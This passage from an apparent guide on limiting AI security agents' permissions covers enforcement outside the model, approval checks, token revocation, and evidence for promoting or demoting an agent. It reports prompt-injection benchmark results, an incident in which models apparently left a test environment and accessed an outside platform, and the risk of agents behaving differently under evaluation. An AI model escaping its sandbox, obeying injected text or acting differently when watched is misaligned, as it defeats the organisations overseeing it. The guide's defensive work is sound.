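Several modest rights can add up to a power that nobody meant to grant. Suppose an agent may read mail, look up login methods and close cases. None of these rights lets it disable an account or isolate a machine, but together they could let an attacker take over accounts unnoticed. Some services send password-reset links by email, the directory shows which accounts lack a second login factor, and closing a case hides the alert that a takeover would raise. The damage calculation needs a separate line for such a combination, with the number of accounts it can reach and its cost.

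OpenAI recommends testing combinations of capabilities as well as single ones. Its examples are access to sensitive data plus the ability to send external messages, and a command shell plus an unrestricted network connection. Microsoft advises using tools that analyse permissions in aggregate. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes checking combinations as part of granting access. His design sets a ceiling for each role, narrows it to the current task, and prohibits certain combinations.

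The chain can also run through several agents, so *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) analyses how the permissions of an organisation's agents could combine before any of the agents runs. The invented organisation could start with its table of 17 operations, which contains 136 pairs and 680 groups of three. A script can list them all and pick out those that combine private data with an outside connection, or a change with a way to hide it. Two agents that pass each other free text should count as one in this check.

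Always choosing the smallest set of permissions that does the job doesn't fully avoid the problem, because some tasks have more than one minimal set. These sets allow different operations, but removing any permission from one would stop it from doing the job. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found no single smallest set for about 30% to 33% of the Microsoft Graph tasks it examined and 3.2% of the tasks for Google's services.

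The team can't choose between permission sets by privilege rating alone, either. Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 Graph endpoints (the addresses that programs send requests to) and one that reaches 11. The team also has to compare what each set could do in the team's systems, and can use the damage calculation for this.

### Experiments on enforcement outside the model

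The damage limit assumes that an attack has already taken control. Researchers have also measured how often a check outside the model stops one.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts such a check between an agent and its tools. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary software then checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. A solver, a program that works out what a set of rules logically permits, compares them with the old ones. Rules that only narrow the agent's powers take effect at once, while rules that expand them need approval. A team building a similar system should treat a swap, which removes one permission and adds another, as an expansion.

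Shi and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark with ten other scenarios. They report that the agents completed legitimate tasks at about the same rate as before.

These results came from a setting where the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the expansions, no attack succeeded. But the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, and in Anthropic's test ordinary users stopped fewer than one dangerous command in seven. Only 6% of the rule changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have few to read.

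Most of the tests used GPT-4o, and newer models are less vulnerable to begin with. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without the check and 0.5% with it. Even a low success rate matters when attackers can keep trying. If each hostile email had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The researchers also excluded two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. No rule about tools could catch these, because the user asked the agent to book a hotel. A security agent makes the same kind of mistake when an attacker persuades it to label a real intrusion harmless, so the 1.0% figure doesn't measure wrong verdicts.

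*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises the approach for covering only tool calls and for depending on correct rules. It adds that hostile text in a tool's results might loosen the rules. The solver detects such loosening, but this protects the organisation only if someone then refuses the change.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) addresses the preceding step, choosing the permissions. Its program takes the tool calls an agent plans to make and calculates the smallest set of OAuth permissions that covers them. On invented requests to ten real applications, such as Gmail and Slack, the program added only 1% to 6% to the running time. Language models given the same job chose permissions that allowed, on average, 1.03 to 2.19 times as many operations.

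Zhu and colleagues also found six real connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector asked for permissions covering 50 operations when it needed only 32, and the extra ones included changing and deleting email. Microsoft's `Mail.Read` was another misleading permission name they found, because it looks like a subset of `Mail.ReadWrite` but isn't. Their tests didn't measure attacks, and the system doesn't prevent misuse of a permission the user has granted.

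*Beyond OAuth* (2026) goes further and authorises only the exact operations that a task implies. An ordinary OAuth scope might allow any bank transfer, while this system would allow one transfer to one recipient. The paper reports that the system allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call on AgentDojo and in one other deployment, but these are its developers' own results and need independent confirmation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of such designs, notes that a task's limits can be ambiguous and that a manipulated request may be too broad. It adds that the field has no agreed way to evaluate these designs, and recommends measuring wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

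Training the model to choose tools with only the privileges a task needs seems to achieve less. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), training reduced the rate of over-privileged choices on an outside benchmark only from 45.04% to 38.05%. The paper recommends using such training alongside permission checks, not instead of them. A team also cannot rely on its agent framework to supply those checks. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that common frameworks, by default, treat an agent as authorized to use any tool it has been given.

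### Tests closer to security work

None of the benchmarks above contains a security case. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) used 200 real incidents from a financial organisation's security team. For each incident, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each drafted two response plans from a list of five actions, such as isolating a machine or restoring it. They drafted one plan with the organisation's approval rules in the prompt and one without, for a total of 800 plans.

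| Model | Plans that broke a rule, without rules in the prompt | Plans that broke a rule, with rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |

The same prompt text helped one model slightly and made the other much worse, which is strong evidence against relying on a prompt to enforce approval. A rule checker outside the models then removed all 466 unapproved actions, 431 of which would have restored a machine.

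Barbieri and colleagues also report that the checker never reduced the overlap between a plan and what analysts had actually done. It could hardly have done so, because the restorations and isolations it removed match, in number, those that the models proposed but the analysts hadn't carried out. The experiment also involved no attacks on the models, and no part of the plans was executed. It shows that a simple checker can enforce approval rules on realistic cases, but not how well it would work against an attacker.

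Koutidis and colleagues came closer to a working response system. Their agent could choose only from a short list of action types, software checked the format of each target, and a person had to approve every action. They fed it 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, and it proposed 41 actions:

| Simulated attack | Proposed actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 36 address blocks | Right action and right target |
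| A program giving an intruder remote control | 1 request to stop a process | Right action, wrong target |
| Misuse of a valid account | 4 address blocks | Wrong action, since the agent should have disabled the account |

None of the 41 actions ran, because nobody approved them. The researchers say the format check would have rejected the wrong process anyway, but a format check can't tell when a valid process number belongs to the wrong program. The permitted list limited the harm a bad choice could do, but it didn't improve the choice. The four misplaced address blocks were on the list, and if an analyst had approved them, the intruder's account would still have worked.

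### What the surveys show

The most widely repeated figure in favour of tight permissions comes from Teleport (2026), which sells identity and access systems. The company commissioned Eleven Market Research to interview 205 security and infrastructure leaders in December 2025. Of the organisations whose AI systems had excessive permissions, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to what each task required. Teleport also says on its website that least privilege "decreases incident rates by 4.5x", but the survey shows only a correlation.

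The survey can't support that claim. Respondents judged their own permissions and incidents, and the 59% counted as having an incident include those who only strongly suspected one. If the two permission groups cover all respondents and use the same definition of an incident, only about 59 of the 205 organisations had limited permissions, and about ten of those reported an incident. The survey also covered much more than security agents, including compliance automation and the use of chat tools to run systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*.

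Other explanations fit the numbers equally well. An organisation that has had an incident will examine its permissions and find that they were too broad, while one that hasn't may never check. A company that uses AI in more systems will probably grant it more access and also have more opportunities for something to go wrong. Organisations most confident in their AI deployments reported more than twice as many incidents as less confident ones, but this doesn't show that confidence causes incidents, and InfoQ (2026) notes that Teleport's report doesn't explain the difference.

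In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 53% of organisations said their agents exceed their permissions occasionally or sometimes, and only 8% said they never do. The article doesn't give the number of respondents. It counts an agent as exceeding its permissions when it goes beyond what its owner intended, such as a purchasing agent that should only suggest suppliers but emails one. Unless the software has a flaw, that agent must have had permission to send the email. The survey therefore suggests that many organisations grant agents more permissions than they intend to, which tiers are meant to prevent. It doesn't show how much damage tiers would prevent by doing so, and neither survey covered whether organisations separated reading, recommending and executing.

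### What tiering does not stop

The damage calculation counts a wrong verdict as zero because the agent has changed nothing, but a wrong verdict can leave a real intruder undisturbed. The team has to estimate the harm from missed attacks using its records of how often the agent is wrong and how long intruders go unnoticed.

Permitted data can also leak, and a row count gives a working password the same weight as any other row. The team should separately report how many live credentials, private messages and restricted cases each identity can reach.

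A deceived approver can authorise a harmful action that passes every check. The caps limit the number of targets but not their importance, so an attacker who knows about the caps will aim for a few valuable ones.

A compromised broker removes most of the protection at once. If one broker can both isolate machines and disable accounts, the maximum damage returns to $6.72 million, the same as for the administrator account. If two brokers split these jobs, the one that isolates machines could still do $6.36 million in damage. An alarm in the endpoint tool, independent of the broker, could cut detection time to a minute and save all but 60 workstations, but it would not save the domain controllers.

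An agent may also find a route that bypasses its tools. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate reported that OpenAI's models had gone beyond their testing environment during a cyber evaluation run without the usual safeguards, and had accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. A broker can check only the requests it receives. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in one version of their system, which can't check tools built into the agent.

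The team therefore has to include everything the agent's machine can reach, such as saved passwords, open network connections and other services that accept its requests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts all of these in an agent's blast radius. If the phishing reader runs on a machine with an administrator's saved session for the endpoint tool, it can do as much damage as the administrator could with that tool, even though its own account can only read.

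## Testing the tiers and changing an agent's authority

The low damage figures for separate tiers depend on every control working. The team should try to break each control before launch, and afterwards widen the agent's authority only when the evidence supports it.

### Tests before launch

The tester should send these requests directly, not through the model. If the model declines a forbidden action, the test doesn't show whether the permissions would block it, and the model may attempt the action later.

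| Test | How to run it | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden operations | Send each one with the agent's real credentials | The target system refuses |
| Altered approval | Approve a command, then change one parameter | The broker refuses |
| Caps | Request one isolation too many, and send two requests at once for the last place | The broker refuses the extra request |
| Revocation | Disable the identity while sending a harmless query every ten seconds | Every service refuses within the time the damage calculation assumes |
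| Rollback | Release test laptops at home and in the office after disabling the agent | Every laptop reconnects |

The first test covers 17 operations for each of six identities, which makes 102 combinations, and most of them should fail. An error message alone doesn't prove that a permission is missing, because the endpoint tool will reject a request from any account if the test device doesn't exist. The tester should first make the call successfully with an authorised account, then repeat it with the agent's account.

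The endpoint tool can't refuse every forbidden operation. For example, the broker's credential can isolate domain controllers as well as laptops, so only the broker's policy stops an agent from isolating a domain controller. The tester should check this policy on a spare server that the register lists as a domain controller, because if the policy is faulty, the test would take a real one offline.

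To test approvals, the tester should change the operation, target, settings, case and expiry one at a time, then try to use a valid approval twice. Removing a permission during a run is another useful test. If the next call still works, some component is relying on an old permission check. Microsoft also recommends practising recovery from errors that have no release command, such as an agent creating tickets in bulk by mistake.

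### How long a revoked token keeps working

Disabling an agent's identity in Entra stops it from getting new tokens, but the ones it already holds may keep working. The service that receives a token normally checks its signature and expiry time without checking with Entra that the account is still active. Microsoft gives the default token lifetime as one hour, and ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) puts the delay before access ends at up to 90 minutes. At one isolation a second, someone with a 90-minute token for the endpoint tool could isolate 5,400 workstations after the team had disabled the account, compared with 300 for a five-minute token.

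Continuous access evaluation closes part of the gap. When someone disables an account, for example, Entra notifies the receiving service, which then refuses the token before it expires. For identities that belong to programs, the feature covers only requests sent to Microsoft Graph, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. The program has to opt in, and the feature doesn't support managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft's cloud manages. The account reader's token for Graph could therefore stop working quickly, while the broker's token for Defender's separate interface would probably last until it expired.

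ERNW, a security firm, timed the feature for user accounts on four Microsoft services. SharePoint and Teams mostly refused the token within 10 to 40 seconds, but Exchange often took up to five minutes. Graph took anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. These are rough figures from three measurements per combination. ERNW also found support in only 33 of the 740 Microsoft resources whose tokens it could inspect, and no sign of it in Intune.

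Some tokens covered by Entra's continuous access evaluation last up to 28 hours, so if Entra sends no notification, a thief can use one for much longer than an ordinary token. Removing a role isn't among the documented events that trigger a notification, so the team should time how long role removal and account disabling each take to cut off access. It should also test deletion, because michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes deleting an application's identity and still being able to send requests to Graph. Microsoft may have fixed this since.

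An administrator can also mark an application as compromised, which makes Entra revoke its access, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). Blocking new sign-ins requires a separate access policy. The team should time its chosen method on every service the agent uses and use the slowest time in the damage calculation.

### Trial running

In a trial run, the agent works on live alerts and records its proposals, but the broker executes nothing. Analysts make their own decisions before seeing the agent's. Hospitals test AI in the same way. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, evaluators hid an AI system's output from radiologists and clinicians and reviewed it afterwards. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the research, found that such trials have no standard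 method even in medicine. A security team therefore has to decide beforehand which cases count and who settles disagreements, or it may be tempted to choose rules that favor the agent.

In four weeks, the invented organisation would collect 11,200 verdicts. If 1% of alerts come from attacks, about 112 of those verdicts would concern attacks, and the team should report them separately. Analysts would carry out only about 18 isolations in the same period.

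The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so the trial should use the same prompt, tools and queue as live work, with no sign that the agent's proposals won't take effect. A trial still can't show whether a release command would have reached the laptop, or how carefully analysts will read the proposals six months later.

### What agreement with analysts shows

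Suppose analysts judge 95% of cases correctly. A perfect agent would agree with them on 95% of cases, while an agent that made the same mistakes as the analysts would agree with them on every case. Choosing the agent with the higher agreement rate would therefore select the worse one. Medical researchers have the same problem, and *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* notes that errors in the reference can make a new test look better or worse than it is.

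Some disagreements aren't errors, since two analysts may have good reasons to handle the same alert differently. *REFINE* (2026), a method for improving triage agents with analysts' past decisions, treats those decisions as judgements that reflect an organisation's priorities and tolerance for risk. For each disagreement in the trial, a senior analyst should look for further evidence and record whether the agent was wrong, the analyst was wrong or both decisions were reasonable.

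Cases where the agent and the analyst agree need checking too, because both may have missed the same attack. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may receive no further review, so the attack could continue unnoticed. The senior analyst should therefore reopen a random sample of the alerts that both called harmless, preferably a few weeks later, when more evidence may have appeared.

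Agreement is even weaker evidence once analysts have seen the proposal. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a positive test result may lead readers to search the reference images more carefully. If the result is also used to make the final diagnosis, the test will look more accurate than it is. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments with AI support and reversed 67 of their initial judgements to match the AI's advice. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one.

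The design of the approval screen can also affect the figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. If approving takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation, tired analysts will approve more. After launch, the team should have some analysts keep judging a sample of cases blind, and use only those decisions as evidence of accuracy. Blind judgements can still be wrong. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, treats a reference's independence and accuracy as separate properties.

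### How many clean cases are enough

Let p be the agent's true error rate and assume that the cases are independent. The chance of n correct proposals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact formula for small medical trials and warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm.

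After 60 isolations without an error, the agent's true error rate could still be as high as 4.9%. To show that it is below 1%, the team would need 299 correct isolations in a row, or about five quarters' worth. One error would raise the requirement to 473 isolations.

These figures are optimistic if the team counts only the isolations that analysts approved, because analysts have already refused the ones they saw were wrong. The count must include those refused proposals. The team must also look hard for mistakes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. If the organisation notices only half of its wrong isolations, the 4.9% becomes about 10%.

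The cases must also be independent. If 20 of the 60 isolations followed the same phishing email, they are closer to one case than to 20, and the limit rises to about 7%. The team also has to calculate the limit for the cases in which the agent will act alone. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the 3/n rule to subgroups of patients, and the team can apply it to subgroups of detections. If only 20 of the 60 isolations came from detections on the proposed unattended list, the exact limit for those 20 is 14%.

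### Promotion after one clean quarter

In Zeltser's sample row for isolating endpoints, one quarter of accurate isolations is grounds for letting the agent act without approval, though only on high-confidence detections and up to five workstations per incident. Two false isolations in a quarter return it to approval. At 60 isolations a quarter, the two rules would have these effects:

| True error rate | Chance of a clean quarter | Chance of two or more errors |
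|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 12% |
| 2% | 30% | 34% |
| 5% | 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 99% |

A quarter without errors is good evidence against an error rate of 10%, but it barely helps distinguish 1% from 2%. In a smaller organisation with ten isolations a quarter, an agent could make no errors in a quarter and still have a true error rate of up to 26%. A promotion rule should therefore require a set number of cases, however long they take to collect.

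One reply is that the caps make a higher error rate tolerable, and for ordinary laptops this is convincing. If 5% of a quarter's 20 unattended isolations were wrong, that one mistake would cost the organisation $200 on its own figures. Making one real threat wait half an hour for approval would cost $5,000, as much as 25 wrong isolations. Even if every unattended isolation were wrong, the limit of six in 24 hours would hold the loss to $1,200 a day.

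The reply only works where each mistake is cheap. Wrongly isolating a domain controller would cost $500,000, so at the same 5% error rate, mistakes would cost an average of $25,000 per isolation, and even a cap of one isolation would allow the full loss. The caps also don't help much against an attacker who deliberately triggers the detection on one important laptop.

One quarter with 60 cases and no errors is therefore enough to grant an agent narrow authority over ordinary workstations. The manager who approves the grant should record the error rate the organisation is accepting and why it can tolerate that rate, without claiming that the agent has proved reliable.

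### Demotion, expiry and changes to the agent

A person should always decide whether to promote an agent, but demotion can be automatic. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend procedures that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The broker can count false isolations and turn off unattended action after the second. Someone outside the security team should decide which isolations were false, because analysts who would have to approve requests at night after a demotion have a reason to record a mistake as justified. A single serious error, such as isolating a payroll laptop on payday, should be enough to demote the agent.

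Every grant also needs an expiry date. In Zeltser's scheme, unattended actions on that date go back to requiring approval until the accountable person renews the grant based on the agent's recent record. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. The broker can enforce the date as a condition in its policy. The date should fall on a weekday morning, so the on-call analyst knows about the change before the first night it applies.

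The organisation should reopen the decision as soon as the model changes, because the clean cases came from the old one. This makes an error rate below 1% hard to demonstrate, since the organisation would need 15 months of isolations from an unchanged agent and the vendor may well replace the model before then.

Replaying old cases would help the organisation test a new model. It could preserve the records behind its last 300 isolations and let the model search them, as Tsegai and colleagues did with recorded activity. It would first have to remove the analysts' conclusions. Old cases are also poor preparation for a new kind of attack.

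Other changes call for other tests:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model or prompt | Replay of old cases, then a short trial run |
| Tool, connector or permission | Forbidden operations for every identity that uses it |
| Broker or its policy | Altered approvals, caps and rollback |
| Login settings or token lifetimes | Revocation |

The team has to notice a change before it can test it. The agencies recommend cryptographic integrity checks on an agent's task definitions, and proof that the agent is running unmodified code. The broker could store a fingerprint of the approved prompt, tool list and model version with each grant, and require approval for every action if the fingerprint changes. A vendor might alter a hosted model without changing its version name, so the team should also run the same 20 test cases every week and compare the answers.

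### Permission drift

An agent's permissions can drift from the recorded ones without anyone deciding that they should. Microsoft describes a pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad reading role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and adds more access than the new job requires. It recommends requiring re-approval whenever a workflow changes materially.

A script can check for drift every night. It should list what each of the six identities can do, including rights inherited from groups, and compare the list with the table of operations. It should also compare the broker's caps, exclusion list and unattended rules with the approved versions. The script needs its own read-only account, which the people who run the agent can't change.

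A vendor can expand what an existing permission allows, so an agent's authority can change even when the lists match. Repeating the forbidden-operations test every month would catch this.

### One isolation grant from launch to demotion

The history of one grant at the invented organisation might look like this:

| Time | Event | Authority afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4 | Trial run, with 18 isolations by analysts and 19 proposals by the agent | None |
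| Week 5 | The agent passes the launch tests | Isolation with approval |
| Weeks 5–17 | 60 proposals, none of them wrong | Isolation with approval |
| Week 18 | Promotion for two detections, at night, expiring after 13 weeks | Unattended isolation within the caps |
| Week 21 | First false isolation | No change |
| Week 26 | Second false isolation | Isolation with approval |

In the trial, the agent's extra proposal counted as a disagreement until a senior analyst examined the laptop and found an infection the team had missed. Over the next 13 weeks, a reviewer checked all 60 proposals against later evidence.

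Until week 18, only the fixed playbook could isolate a laptop unattended. The security operations manager then approved unattended isolation for two more detections, which require the agent to read the case before deciding. Only 20 of the 60 clean proposals came from these detections, so the manager recorded an upper limit of 14% and relied on the caps to make that risk acceptable. The team added the rule to the broker's policy.

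In week 21, the agent wrongly isolated a laptop at two in the morning because the support desk had installed a new remote-help program that resembled an intruder's tool. An analyst released the laptop 40 minutes later. The same program caused a second false isolation in week 26. The errors were more than a week apart, so the circuit breaker didn't trip, but the broker turned off the unattended rule because it had counted two errors in a quarter.

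Demotion is right at first because the team doesn't yet know whether the fault is confined to one program. Otherwise, two mistakes at $200 each would hardly justify making every threat at night wait for an approver. In this case, the team finds the cause within two days, adds the program to the list of approved software and replays the earlier cases. The manager can then restore the agent's authority over the detection unrelated to the errors. The detection involved in the errors should need a fresh run of clean cases first. An agent with a true error rate of only 1% would reach the threshold by chance in about one of every eight quarters, so a demotion doesn't prove that the agent is bad.

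### Records and measures for a reviewer

No analyst approved the second false isolation, so a log that records only approvals would leave its authorisation blank. The authority came from the manager who signed the grant, and the record has to show that:

| Field | Entry for the second false isolation |
|---|---|
| Case and run identifier | The case number, and one identifier shared by every entry from the run |
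| Agent and user | Workstation responder, acting for no user |
| Role and scope | Isolating and releasing workstations |
| Command and fingerprint | Isolate one named laptop for 240 minutes |
| Approval | None |
| Grant | Unattended isolation for this detection, with the manager's name and the expiry date |
| Policy decision | The policy version, the rule that allowed the command, and the count towards each cap |
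| Agent version | The model, prompt and tool list in use |
| Evidence | Links to the detection and the records the agent read |
| Result | When the laptop went offline, when it reconnected, and who released it |
| Later judgement | False isolation, with the reviewer's name and reason |

Microsoft warns that a log containing only the model's response is useless for an investigation, even though it looks like an audit trail. Downstream systems also need to record the agent. Microsoft says the tokens it issues to agents keep the agent's details even when they pass through programs that aren't agents, so the final service can attribute the action correctly.

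A reviewer should compare the broker's log with the endpoint tool's own. An isolation that appears only in the endpoint tool should carry the name of an analyst who used the console. If it doesn't, something has bypassed the broker. The reviewer should also ask for these measures every quarter:

- Wrong proposals and independent cases for each detection, with the 95% upper limit.
- Attacks missed in the blind sample, and planted wrong proposals that analysts approved.
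- The slowest revocation time, and the date of the last successful rollback test.
- The time between a demotion trigger and the change in the broker's policy.
- The number of days on which actual permissions differed from the recorded ones.
- Grants past their renewal date, and renewals without evidence of the agent's record.

If the report lists no false isolations, the reviewer should find out who looked for them and how. The reviewer could also pick five isolations at random and try to reconstruct each from the logs alone, which would quickly show whether the records are good enough.
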